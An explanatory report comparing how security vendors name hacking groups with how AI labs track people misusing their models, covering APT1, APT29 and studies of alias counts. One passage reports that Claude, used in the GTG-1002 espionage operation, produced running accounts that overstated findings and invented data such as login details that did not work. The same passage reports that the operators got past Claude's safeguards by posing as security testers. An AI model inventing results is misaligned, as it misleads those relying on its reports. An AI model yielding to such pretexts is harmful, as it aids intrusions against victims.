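# Lessons from inconsistent cyber threat actor names for tracking AI misuse across labs

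## Background: tracking hackers and tracking the misuse of AI

Threat intelligence is the work of finding out who breaks into computer systems, how they do it and whom they may attack next. Much of what the public reads about it comes from vendors, the security companies that investigate intruders and publish or sell reports on them. Vendors give names to threat actors, the people or groups they believe are behind malicious computer activity. For about two decades, different vendors have given the same actor different names.

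AI labs, the companies that develop AI models and run them as a service, now do similar work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) came two years after the company's first report of this kind, and Anthropic and Google now publish their own. These reports describe misuse actors, people who use a model for harm, with or without hacking. Each lab labels them in its own way. Vendors and labs can see very different things, and whether the labs end up with the same confusion of names as the vendors depends a good deal on that difference.

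### From an intrusion to a named group

In a hypothetical intrusion, an accountant at an industrial pump manufacturer opens an attachment to an email that seems to come from a supplier. The attachment installs a small program, which contacts a web domain that no computer at the firm has contacted before. The program steals a password. The following night, an outsider uses the password to log in to the file server, compresses a folder of design drawings and copies it out of the firm's network.

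The firm runs a vendor's security software, which recorded the new program, the odd connection and the midnight login. The records a company collects from its own products and customers are called telemetry. The vendor's analysts pull out indicators, which are traces that could reveal the same intruder elsewhere: the domain, the address that sent the email, and the attachment's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. The analysts also write down how the intruder carried out each step. ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains, has a number for each such technique: T1566 for the phishing email, T1078 for the use of a valid account, and T1560 for packing up the files before taking them.

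Then the analysts search the telemetry from their other customers. They find the same domain at a shipyard two months earlier, and the same small program at a university. The three intrusions now seem to belong together, so the analysts group them into an activity cluster and give it a working label. Nobody has yet worked out who did it. Attribution is the judgement that a particular actor, organisation or state carried out the activity, and a cluster can exist for a long time without it.

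Real teams work in much the same order. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025), a study of how vendors name threat actors, describes how analysts gather observations about an intrusion and link them into clusters. Each cluster eventually gets a name for internal use, and published reports sometimes use the same name. A cluster may not correspond to a single actor, because separate groups reuse each other's malware and servers.

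So the linking is the hard part. An appendix to Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) compares it to investigating burglaries, where a detective looks at how the thief got in, what opened the safe and whether the thief knew what to take. A tool that anyone can download proves very little, so in the pump case the link to the university means almost nothing if the small program is free on the internet. A custom backdoor (a hidden way into a system) that has turned up nowhere else is far better evidence, although Mandiant would generally not rest an attribution on it alone.

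Mandiant attributes two intrusions to the same group when it has enough indicators to show the link "beyond a reasonable doubt". No judge or jury tests the evidence, though, and another vendor may use a different standard. Mandiant also defines a group by the people in it, while its analysts mostly see tools and habits. These can be hard to match to a group because people change groups, lend each other malware and work for several employers at once.

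How much a vendor can link depends on where its products run. BushidoToken warns in *Threat Group Naming Schemes In Cyber Threat Intelligence* that an attack that looks narrowly targeted in a small vendor's data can turn out to be widespread in the much larger collections that Microsoft or CrowdStrike hold. Feike Hacquebord of the vendor Trend Micro made a similar point in Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Intelligence*, saying that the teams may be working on one puzzle without all having the same pieces.

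### The APT1 report

Some practitioners date the public naming of such groups from 19 February 2013, when Mandiant released its report on a group it called APT1. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for skilled intruders who maintain long-term access to a network. APT1 kept its access to a victim for 356 days on average. Mandiant had observed it break into 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006, and released more than 3,000 indicators so that other defenders could look for it.

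Mandiant's 2013 report on APT1 drew attention for its attribution. In 2010 the company had written that the Chinese government might be authorising such intrusions, but that there was no way to determine the extent of its involvement. By 2013 its analysts had traced APT1 to four large networks in Shanghai. They had watched the intruders log in to their own attack servers 1,905 times, and in over 97% of those sessions the intruders used Shanghai addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese. Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army has its headquarters in the same part of the city, has a similar mission, and requires its staff to know English. Mandiant concluded that APT1 was Unit 61398. The only alternative it could offer was that a secret organisation of mainland Chinese speakers had been doing the same work for years just outside the unit's gates. The argument is strong, but it rests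 on accumulated coincidence, as attribution usually does even when a vendor is confident.

Lemos (2013), in *Chinese Military Group Identified in Attacks on U.S. Networks*, described the APT1 report as the first time that security experts had publicly tied an ongoing campaign to a group linked to China's military. A day later, Virus Bulletin's *Hundreds of APTs linked to Chinese Army department* (2013) noted that many earlier reports had pointed to China, but said this one was too detailed to dismiss as publicity. Jamie Collier, then an adviser at Mandiant, went further and told Infosecurity Magazine that the report was "the birth of commercial cyber threat intelligence". It is probably safer to say that APT1 set the pattern for such reports by combining a label, a body of evidence, a list of indicators and a culprit. It did not settle the group's name, and the Council on Foreign Relations'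 *PLA Unit 61398* lists several others, including Comment Crew, Comment Panda and TG-8223.

Mandiant expected that publishing the report would lead the unit to change its techniques, and knew that some indicators lose their value soon after they become public. It also believed it had seen only a small fraction of what APT1 had done. In *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, the company's announcement, McWhorter (2013) conceded that no single entity could fully understand a group that had spied for so many years.

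### What a lab sees

AI labs' investigators follow a routine similar to that of security vendors. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Disrupting means banning the accounts, and strengthening means using the findings to improve safeguards. Leads come from both inside and outside the lab. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. Anthropic had found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. OpenAI's investigation of a network in Cambodia, described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), began with a tip from WhatsApp.

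Once a lab's investigators have identified an account, they can read what its user typed. This is their main advantage over a vendor, which usually arrives after an intrusion and works from what the intruder left behind. The lab has a record of the work in progress, often in plain language. In one scam network that OpenAI banned, a few users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Users also asked for daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum the scammers hoped to extract at the end.

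Besides prompts, AI labs have account data: the email address used to register, the times of use, the network address of each connection and, for a paying customer, the payment details. OpenAI used several of these to infer that the operators of a small set of accounts, which drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, were in mainland China. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese, worked mainly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. They also wrote in simplified characters, the mainland standard, whereas someone in Hong Kong would typically use traditional ones. Mandiant used language settings in a similar way in 2013.

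Tracking the misuse of AI has the same limits as tracking hackers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns. In one, the prompts contained vocabulary typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for. One social media account in that campaign had shared images with an earlier operation, but OpenAI judged this insufficient to prove a connection.

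AI misuse includes a wider range of harms than security vendors deal with. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output). Several of these may involve no breached network, so no vendor would have telemetry to compare.

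An account also doesn't reliably correspond to one person. Guru and colleagues count and score their 832 accounts as 832 actors, so someone who held three of the accounts could appear three times. One account can also cover several people. Many customers reach a model through an API key, a secret code that lets their software use the model and charges the use to their account. Thieves collect these keys from poorly secured websites and apps. When a thief uses one, the activity looks like the customer's own, and the payment details lead to the customer. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

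### What a lab does not see

A lab cannot look inside the victims' networks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, and spent ten days mapping it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002, and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. Claude's running account of the attack frequently overstated the findings and sometimes contained invented data, such as login details that did not work, so anyone who took the logs at face value would have recorded thefts that never happened.

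Scams raise the same difficulty, because the main evidence of the damage is what the scammers wrote. Their messages in the "kill" value case suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

A lab also cannot see into another lab's service. Anthropic wrote of the espionage case that "we only have visibility into Claude usage". OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group that wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT and looked into automating the job with DeepSeek, a Chinese lab's model. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead, or with which model. Some models run on the user's own machines, where no lab keeps logs. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model had refused. The same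 user later returned to have some status reports edited, which showed OpenAI that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model. If the user had taken the reports elsewhere too, OpenAI would have seen only the refused request.

Google is a partial exception because it owns both an AI model, Gemini, and a security vendor, Mandiant. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini and on Mandiant's work for breached clients. It describes a script that exploited a previously unknown flaw. The script's tidy textbook style and made-up severity score gave Google's analysts high confidence that an AI model had helped. They did not believe the model was Gemini, and even with both sources they could not identify which one it was.

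Sometimes a single piece of evidence connects the two views. In the phishing case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that, according to outside reports, had also sent phishing messages. The address linked OpenAI's account data to activity that two vendors were already tracking.

### Event, flaw and actor

People tracking misuse may want to track the event, the flaw or the actor. The event is what happened, such as someone copying drawings from a pump maker's server one night. The flaw is the weakness that let it happen, and the actor is whoever did it. The three do not correspond one to one, but they are easy to confuse because a news story usually contains all of them.

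In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking actor whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029 targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The actor found an undocumented bug in WordPress, the website software, that made it possible to create an administrator account without a valid login, and used this one bug successfully on at least four websites. The same actor also took about 140,000 records, some of them showing people's political opinions, from a campaign management platform through an exposed search function. Fixing the WordPress bug protects every site that installs the fix, whoever the intruder is, but it does not stop the actor from attacking in other ways, and banning the actor does not fix the bug.

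An attack that uses AI can exploit flaws in both the victim's systems and the AI's safeguards. MITRE's entry on the GTG-1002 operation gives the campaign a name, lists the techniques by number and mentions a bug in a victim's server that the intruders exploited. The victim can repair that bug, but the intruders also got past Claude's safeguards, which only Anthropic can repair. They did it by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences.

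Publicly known software flaws have standard ID numbers, and several public databases collect events involving AI. But each security vendor and AI lab keeps its own list of threat actors.

That would matter less if misuse actors each used only one lab's models, but some use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes actors, apparently from China, who seem to have used or tried to use the models of both OpenAI and another American lab. In October of that year, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported seeing such actors "increasingly". Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked group using a relay program that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so that its members can share access and costs. These cases don't show how common the practice is, but they come from two companies with separate data.

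Suppose the intruder at the pump firm had used one lab's model to write the supplier's email and another lab's model to debug the small program. The first lab has a draft email but doesn't know whether anyone sent it. The second has some code. The vendor has the finished email and program, but no account to connect them to. Both labs eventually ban the user, who registered with a different email address at each, connected through a VPN and paid with stolen cards. Each lab files the case under its own label, and neither has an obvious way to know that the other banned the same person.

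## How one hacking group acquires many names

The vendor in the pump case has a cluster of three intrusions and needs a name for it. Suppose the same people also broke into a turbine maker in the same month, and a second vendor protects that company. The second vendor's analysts don't know about the intrusions at the pump maker, the shipyard or the university. Nobody has published anything on the group, so each vendor makes up its own name.

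SecurityWeek's *What's in a Threat Group Name?* (2021), which draws on interviews with researchers at several vendors, describes a similar sequence. Brian Bartholomew of Kaspersky recalled that around 2005 the names still came from government, where a few agencies could take a year to agree on one. Private researchers had no clearance to read the agencies' work. Once companies began to make money from their own research, they needed their own names, and the names started to conflict.

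### From a working label to a permanent name

Vendors tend to start by giving a new cluster of activity a deliberately plain label. Mandiant uses UNC, short for "uncategorised", followed by a number. When its analysts can trace the activity to a coherent group but are not yet confident about the motive, they may switch to TEMP followed by a word, as in Infosecurity Europe's example, TEMP.Periscope. Microsoft uses Storm followed by a four-digit number.

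Mandiant's UNC labels let it publish early. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) describes three levels of attribution. At the lowest level, analysts link related addresses and domains. At the second, they work out the group's skills, habits and motives so that they can anticipate what it will do. At the highest, they identify the people or the sponsor. An UNC label requires only the lowest level, so Mandiant can warn its customers while its analysts continue to debate the group's identity, sometimes for more than a year.

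Microsoft (2023) aims to know an actor's infrastructure, tools, victims and motivation before it grants a permanent name in place of a Storm number. Some Storm clusters never meet that standard. Analysts merge the others into an actor that already has a name, which widens that actor's definition, or combine several into a new actor. The set of intrusions behind a name can therefore grow while the name stays the same, so two vendors' names that matched well one year may match badly the next.

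Analysts can also link a cluster to a named group without merging the two. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution*, a guide for users of Google's platform, defines "suspected" as high or moderate confidence in a link and "possible association" as low confidence. The public rarely sees these grades. As SecurityWeek pointed out, news stories usually list the names in brackets, perhaps with "aka", and readers cannot tell how closely the groups overlap.

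A single company can give the same group several names over time. Mandiant first called one group UNC902, then TEMP.Warlock, then FIN11, where FIN marks a financially motivated group. In July 2026 Google, which now owns Mandiant, renamed it RAZOR COMET. The old names stay in circulation and remain useful. Roa and colleagues note that a temporary name is often the only link between an early report, with its indicators, and the vendor's later reporting.

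A name can also be split when it turns out to cover several groups. Winnti is a remote-access tool that threat actors have used since 2010. Analysts at first attributed all activity involving it to one "Winnti Group", and only later worked out that several actors were behind it. Collier and Ronis blame inconsistent methods and dubious clustering for making the name meaningless. They also warn that a vendor that demands too much proof before merging clusters leaves defenders waiting. Each vendor has to balance merging too readily against merging too slowly, and there is no reason to expect them all to strike the same balance.

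### The naming schemes

When a vendor gives a cluster a permanent name, it follows its own naming conventions. Names in the largest schemes now combine a word for the country or motive with a word for the particular group.

| Type of actor | CrowdStrike | Microsoft, since April 2023 | Mandiant, until July 2026 | Google, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Panda | Typhoon | APT + number | CASTLE |
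| Russia | Bear | Blizzard | APT + number | RELIC |
| Iran | Kitten | Sandstorm | APT + number | ION |
| North Korea | Chollima (a mythical winged horse) | Sleet | APT + number | NEPTUNE |
| Criminals | Spider | Tempest | FIN + number | COMET |

CrowdStrike has used animals in its names for hacking groups since it launched in 2011. CrowdStrike's *Naming Names* gives the example of OPERATOR PANDA, a Chinese state actor that targets telephone companies. The first word of the name often comes from a name already in use for the group. According to an anecdote in SecurityWeek, the "Fancy" in Fancy Bear comes from Sofacy, Kaspersky's name for the same Russian group.

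A name that indicates a country is useful only if the vendor has identified the right one. Changing Fancy Bear to Fancy Panda, and so the attribution from Russia to China, would be a serious embarrassment, although SecurityWeek knew of no such correction as of 2021. Kaspersky avoids this risk by requiring that its names not hint at any actor or government.

Microsoft used to name state actors after chemical elements, criminals after volcanoes and private companies after trees. It had also considered beer flavours and dinosaurs, but dinosaur names were too long to write and too hard to pronounce. By April 2023 it was tracking more than 300 actors, and the 160 working for states outnumbered the 118 elements. That month it retired the system and gave every actor a new name based on the weather. CyberScoop's *Google’s solution to hacker name confusion?* describes complaints from some people in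 the industry that names such as Strawberry Tempest sounded like ice cream or cocktails.

Mandiant's numbers can never run out, but they are hard to remember and a reader learns almost nothing from them. The numbers don't indicate, for example, that APT28 is Russian, APT30 is Chinese and APT33 is Iranian.

Google gave this as one reason for abandoning the numbers on 24 July 2026. The other was that when it bought Mandiant in 2022, its own Threat Analysis Group already tracked many of the same actors under different names. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) describes the replacement. The first word of each name comes from earlier public reporting where possible, so the group widely known as Sandworm went from APT44 and FROZENBARENTS to SANDWORM RELIC. Otherwise, Google generates a random word to avoid bias, and its analysts check it. Google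 began with several dozen of the most active groups. It keeps the old names searchable on its platform and still uses UNC for clusters at an early stage.

Google wanted its naming scheme to be simple enough for others to match with their own, but it cautioned that direct comparisons between the actors they track are rarely possible because no two organisations have exactly the same view of the threats. Everyone else now has several dozen more names to match. Some will be easy to mix up. For example, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE is Google's name for a North Korean group, while Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a Russian one.

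### The names of APT29

Mandiant calls Midnight Blizzard APT29, and CrowdStrike calls it Cozy Bear. Few groups have better-documented names. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT29* (2017, last revised 31 July 2026) describes a group active since at least 2008 and attributed to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

In December 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had planted a backdoor in software updates from SolarWinds, an American company whose customers included government agencies. FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, called the intruders UNC2452. The security firm Volexity called them Dark Halo and said they were the same actor as UNC2452, but Recorded Future (2020) observed that FireEye had not substantiated this. The Washington Post, citing unnamed government sources, was already reporting that the intruders were APT29. Microsoft called them Nobelium, and CrowdStrike called them StellarParticle.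 CrowdStrike's chief executive used that name before a Senate committee in February 2021 because the company had not independently verified a link to Russia.

In April 2021 the American and British governments attributed the SolarWinds operation to the SVR, and their public statements referred to APT29 and Cozy Bear. Six months later Bartholomew told SecurityWeek that Kaspersky could see the SolarWinds activity but still could not see its connection to the group already defined as APT29.

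Mandiant and Microsoft also disagreed about which activity belonged to the group. *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe* (Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues, 2021) described two more clusters: UNC2652, which sent phishing emails to diplomats, and UNC3004, which broke into cloud service providers to reach their customers. Microsoft had put both under Nobelium, together with the SolarWinds intruders. Mandiant found it plausible that they were all the same group, but did not have enough evidence to say so with high confidence.

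In April 2022 Mandiant merged UNC2652 and UNC2542 into APT29. In May 2022 it added a note to the 2021 report to record that it had also merged UNC2452, roughly 17 months after that label first appeared. According to Collier and Ronis, such decisions take a long time because Mandiant has to verify a link from its own data. Mandiant was still careful not to equate APT29 with Microsoft's Nobelium, and wrote that Nobelium covered "some" APT29 activity.

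The later changes had little to do with evidence. In April 2023 Microsoft replaced all its names for threat actors, and Nobelium became Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft stressed that its analysis of the actors had not changed. In July 2026 Google replaced two names it had been using, Mandiant's APT29 and ICECAP, with ICE RELIC. A week later MITRE's entry listed 14 other names for the group, but not yet ICE RELIC.

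*Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* (Paganini, 2026) describes two new clusters that Google tracks separately, UNC6293 and UNC7005. UNC6293 usually approaches fewer than five people at a time. UNC7005, which Microsoft calls Storm-2945, targets more people, has less technical skill and makes more mistakes, but in one operation it used an email address nearly identical to one UNC6293 had used a year earlier. CyberInsider reports that Google links both clusters to ICE RELIC with moderate confidence. Google may eventually merge them into ICE RELIC, as Mandiant did with UNC2452, or find that they belong to someone else.

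### Why vendors cannot simply compare notes

Two vendors may not be able to tell quickly whether they are tracking the same group, even if they share evidence. In the hypothetical case, suppose the pump maker's vendor publishes the domain that the intruders used. The turbine maker's vendor searches its own records and finds one connection to that domain, eleven months earlier. The same group might have attacked both firms, but it is also possible that two groups rented the same server or that a third party supplies both groups.

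To find out, the second vendor would need the pump maker's login records, the malware itself and the exact times the intruders were active. The first vendor has probably promised its customer not to hand these over, and would need the turbine maker's records in return. CrowdStrike says the barriers to sharing include customer data protection, intellectual property and the presence of some vendors from countries with a poor record on confidentiality. Roa and colleagues add that many countries' national security laws forbid this kind of sharing.

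Some records would also be of little use to other vendors if shared. CrowdStrike collects data from individual computers and believes an old-fashioned firewall company could not understand it. Even with the same evidence, two teams can disagree about whether it shows one actor, two, or none. MITRE warns readers of its catalogue that organisations' definitions of a group may only partly overlap.

Roa and colleagues took the title of their study from a case in which different names were eventually reconciled. Hesperus was the Greek name for the evening star and Phosphorus the name for the morning star, and ancient observers learned that both were the planet Venus. According to the study, vendors can't reconcile their names the same way because they lack what a star catalogue has, a record of positions. An astronomer who doubts an entry can point a telescope at its position, and can match the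 entry to one in another catalogue even if the names have nothing in common.

An intrusion takes place on particular machines for a limited time, and a vendor with no telemetry from those machines at that time cannot go back and check what happened. Microsoft compares vendors to teams with telescopes that see different parts of the universe, but vendors cannot turn their telescopes to see what another team saw. Astronomers can identify objects by position, and even they did not standardise the names of the planets until 1976 or set up a working group for star names until 2016.

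Threat actors also try to mislead the people watching them. Kaspersky found that malware used against the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a perfect match to components of known North Korean malware, along with clues that pointed elsewhere. The British and American governments eventually attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence.

Google's acquisition of Mandiant is a rough test of the argument that private data keeps names inconsistent. Two teams that had tracked the same actors separately now had one owner, so they could presumably share data that rivals cannot. They did adopt a common set of names, which fits the argument, but this took about four years, so private data is probably not the only cause.

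### The marketing dispute

Marketing is an obvious possible reason that one group acquires many names. About a decade ago, an article on OxPol, a politics blog at the University of Oxford, accused security firms of renaming threat actors that a competitor had already discovered because it is good for the brand. It compared the firms to palaeontologists who gave young and adult dinosaurs of the same species different names, partly because everyone likes to have an animal they named. Similarly, a firm that is quick to coin a name may mistake an old group with new skills for a new group.

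In 2025, after Microsoft and CrowdStrike had agreed to publish a table matching their names for hacking groups, Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* criticised the names themselves. It argues that a name like Wicked Panda is "a form of brand identity" that ties a group to the firm that coined it, glamorises criminals and spies, and can mislead. For example, the names Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon suggest similar groups, but Salt Typhoon gathered intelligence from American telephone companies, while Volt Typhoon prepared to disrupt infrastructure. The essay recommends that everyone say Russia or China where the attribution is clear.

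Some of the people who name groups concede that marketing plays a part. The researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade told SecurityWeek that a company was "being disingenuous" if it denied that marketing mattered in the choice of names. Bartholomew said that marketing or publicity almost always drives public blog posts about a group, though he insisted that good researchers resist the pressure. As an example of what a vendor stands to gain, he cited Fancy Bear, which several vendors had tracked for years under other names. CrowdStrike was the first to name the group publicly when the hack of the Democratic National Committee came out in 2016, and people remember CrowdStrike's name for it.

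Vendors defend their separate names mainly by saying that each has a different view of the same activity. Bartholomew said that Kaspersky's clusters do not match other vendors' one to one, so a shared name would "end up muddying the waters" for customers. CrowdStrike makes a similar case in *Naming Names*, and adds that a country label alone is too coarse because several groups may work for one Chinese ministry. It also will not accept another organisation's attribution without verifying it. For the most serious threats, it would support a periodic joint assessment like those of the American intelligence agencies.

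Just Security argues that a common standard is possible and that the industry lacks the will to adopt one. It points out that NATO has standard names for foreign aircraft and missiles, doctors have an international classification of diseases, and allied intelligence services develop common names for threats. But these examples don't fit vendors well. A second doctor can examine the same patient, and allied services that agree on a name can show each other at least some of the evidence behind it, whereas vendors mostly can't or won't share theirs. Roa and colleagues count financial and strategic incentives among the reasons that telemetry stays private, so part of what looks like a technical obstacle is a commercial choice.

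Differences in telemetry best justify separate names when a group is new. In December 2020 several companies were investigating SolarWinds at once, each with part of the evidence, and none knew enough to justify a shared name. The justification is much weaker for groups that vendors have long agreed on. Jeremy Dallman of Microsoft told SecurityWeek that "Strontium equals APT28 equals Fancy Bear", yet all three names stayed in use. Different telemetry can explain why those names arose, but it hardly explains why they remained in use after the three companies agreed on the group. Habit, customers' familiarity with the old names and brand value seem more likely reasons.

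A vendor can use a rival's name for a group. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, used Microsoft's name, GALLIUM, in a report on a group that had no common name. A month later, Unit 42 announced its own naming scheme so that it could refer more clearly to what it saw in its telemetry.

Just Security wants governments to reduce the number of names for each group by publishing confirmed attributions first, under plain names that vendors would then adopt. The SolarWinds hack is a discouraging precedent. The US and UK governments attributed it to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, in April 2021, but Mandiant took another year to merge UNC2452, its label for the hackers, into APT29.

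## What inconsistent names cost, as far as it has been measured

The SolarWinds intruders had at least six names in public use by the time Mandiant merged UNC2452 into APT29. Having so many names plainly makes the story harder to follow, but how much harm it does is much less clear. Researchers have mostly counted the names, and the people who say the names do harm have rarely tried to measure it.

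### Counting the names

Roa and colleagues published the fullest count in December 2025. They collected 13,371 reports and 3,287 actor names from 15 public sources, along with eight alias tables, which are published lists that match the names different vendors use. Most vendors do not publish a structured list of their own names, so the team wrote rules to identify each name's source (for example, a G followed by four digits is MITRE's) and corrected the results by hand. They still could not assign 1,980 of the names, about 60%, to any vendor.

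The team had to clean the names before comparing them. Some contained typing errors, such as Kimsuki for Kimsuky. Others had an optional "The" or "Group", or a vendor's name in brackets, and a single actor could appear as apt32, APT 32 and APT-32. The team wrote rules to handle these problems, removed all spaces, dashes, underscores and slashes, and put everything in capitals. When they knew which vendor a name came from, they attached the vendor to the name.

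Then they drew a graph in which each name is a point and a line joins two names if any of the eight tables lists one as an alias of the other. Names connected directly or through other names form an alias group, which presumably stands for one actor. If one table matches A with B and another matches B with C, all three are in the same alias group, even if nobody claimed that A was C.

The 3,287 names fell into 977 alias groups. Of these groups, 62% contain one name, 90% contain four or fewer, and 2% contain 15 or more. The largest has more than 500 names, about a sixth of the total. No single actor has that many names, and one doubtful link accounts for about 35% of the alias pairs in that group.

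The paper gives the average size of an alias group as 1 and the median as 3.42, but the two must have been swapped. If 62% of the groups have one name, the median is 1. The average is 3,287 divided by 977, or about 3.4.

The typical actor, with only one name in its alias group, may still have a naming problem. Perhaps only one vendor saw the actor, or perhaps several vendors saw and named it, and no table has connected the names yet. The second case is worse for a reader than APT29's long list of aliases, because nothing leads from one vendor's report to the others. The count also includes it as several actors with one name each.

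Roa and colleagues repeated the count for every year from 2000 to 2025. Most actors went from one name to fewer than three. A very small number reached 10 to 20 names between 2012 and 2018, and more than 30 in later years.

### Which actors collect names

The team then compared the number of names in each alias group with five other features. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures only whether they rise together. For both, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

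| Feature of the alias group | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Number of vendors reporting on it | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Years studied | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| World regions targeted | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Industries targeted | 0.71 | 0.27 |

Actors that vendors have studied for longer tend to have more names. The two figures for years differ so much because the names do not accumulate at a steady rate. For regions and industries, the difference goes the other way, which the study attributes to a few extreme cases that make a weak relationship look strong.

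More attention from vendors probably leads to more names, since each new vendor may coin its own, but these figures can't establish that. The researchers calculated each alias group's features by combining the figures for its names, so part of the correlation is built in. If a faulty table joins two unrelated actors, the group gains both names and reports, which makes the correlation look stronger.

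There are other explanations too. A more active intruder has more victims, who call in more vendors, who write more reports and coin more names. And the more people write about an actor, the more likely someone is to notice that two names refer to it and add them to a table, in which case the attention would reveal aliases that already existed.

### What joining the names adds

Roa and colleagues also tried to measure what a reader gains by combining the names in an alias group. They used Malpedia, a public catalogue that links actors to malware families (sets of closely related malicious programs). For a given set of names, they divided the number of malware families linked to the whole alias group by the number linked to that set alone. A result of 1 means the group's other names add no malware families.

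The highest result was for a set of four names: BASIN, TA416, 60129 and PKPLUG. Malpedia links these names to six malware families, but they belong to an alias group with 81 names and 321 families, 53.5 times as many. Taken literally, this figure means that someone who knew only those four names would be missing 98% of the actor's malware.

That is hard to believe, because a single actor would have used nearly a tenth of the 3,367 programs that Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) counted in all of Malpedia in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*. The 81 names seem more likely to cover several actors, which would inflate the ratio. For illustration, if the true actor had used 30 families, the ratio would be 5. Sets that made up 30% to 60% of their alias group typically had ratios between 1 and 8, although wrong merges could inflate those too.

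After similar cleaning, Saha and colleagues matched Malpedia's 800 actors against the 152 in MITRE ATT&CK and found 145 in both. Only 3.2% of the reports cited by either catalogue appeared in both. The overlap is low largely because Malpedia cites about 17 times as many reports, and the 522 shared reports are more than half of ATT&CK's total. Still, a reader who starts from an ATT&CK entry and finds the same actor in Malpedia will often gain a good deal of further reading, which is a more modest but more believable benefit than a ratio of 53.5.

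### Two vendors on the same actor

The gain from matching two vendors' names for the same threat actor depends on how much the vendors' data already overlap. Few outsiders can check this, because the best-known vendors charge hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and forbid customers to share the data. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, got access when one of them became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors. The organisation let them publish aggregate results provided that they named neither it nor the vendors.

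The study compared the indicators that the two vendors had published from 2013 to 2018 for 22 actors that both claimed to track. On average, the vendors had 2.8% of the network addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file hashes in common. The highest figure for any actor was 21%. The method favored finding overlap, since it treated an indicator as valid for 360 days, while earlier work had used 30. When both vendors listed an indicator, one listed it more than a month after the other on average.

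Inconsistent names made the study harder. The vendors had attached an actor's name to 60% of their indicators, but the researchers could match only about 30% of all indicators to a common actor, so they had to leave roughly half of the labelled ones out of the comparison. They matched names using an alias table that the security researcher Florian Roth maintains, and they could not check its accuracy. If the table is wrong about some of the 22 actors, the overlap is low partly because the vendors were tracking different people.

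Inconsistent names did not cause the low overlap, since a shared name would not have added any indicators to either vendor's list. Overlap is also low between feeds that have little to do with actors' names. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) examined a broad range of public and commercial feeds and found serious limitations. According to Bouwman and colleagues, it and another recent study confirmed that any two feeds have at most 10% in common. The feeds in this earlier research were mostly plain lists of malicious addresses and similar data.

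The low overlap affects how much a customer loses by missing a match. With an overlap of 4%, a customer of two vendors who doesn't notice that two names mean the same actor may overlook almost everything the second vendor knows about that actor. The customer would lose very little if the vendors had nearly the same indicators. A customer of only one vendor has less to gain from a match, because vendors usually leave the indicators out of their public reports.

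These figures come from one customer's subscriptions and stop at the end of 2018, but people still use them. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) quotes the range of 2.5% to 4.0% to argue that paid feeds would add little coverage, but it did not test any paid feeds.

### Extra work for researchers and software

The best-documented harm is to people who combine data from many vendors. Yin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *APT-ClaritySet*, had to gather 1,553 names from more than 200 sources and reduce them to about 960 possible actors before they could reliably label a large collection of malware by actor. Three experienced analysts reviewed a selection focused on the doubtful matches. In the finished collection of 25,923 samples, the standard names grouped together 9,367 (36%) that inconsistent labels might otherwise have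 separated.

Yin and colleagues also checked an earlier collection and found 60 duplicate files with conflicting actor labels, a tiny share of its 63,152 usable samples. Some of the conflicts may not be labeling errors, since different actors do use the same malware.

Software that reads threat reports has the same trouble. *BEACON* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three articles about one campaign against users of Oracle's business software, which call the culprit Cl0p, Clop and Graceful Spider. A program that compares spellings can match the first two names but not the third, and it may wrongly merge APT40 with APT41. Li and colleagues built a program that also compares the ATT&CK techniques described alongside each name. It beat every competitor by at least 9% at linking reports, and by at least 27% on names that differed in spelling or had nothing in common.

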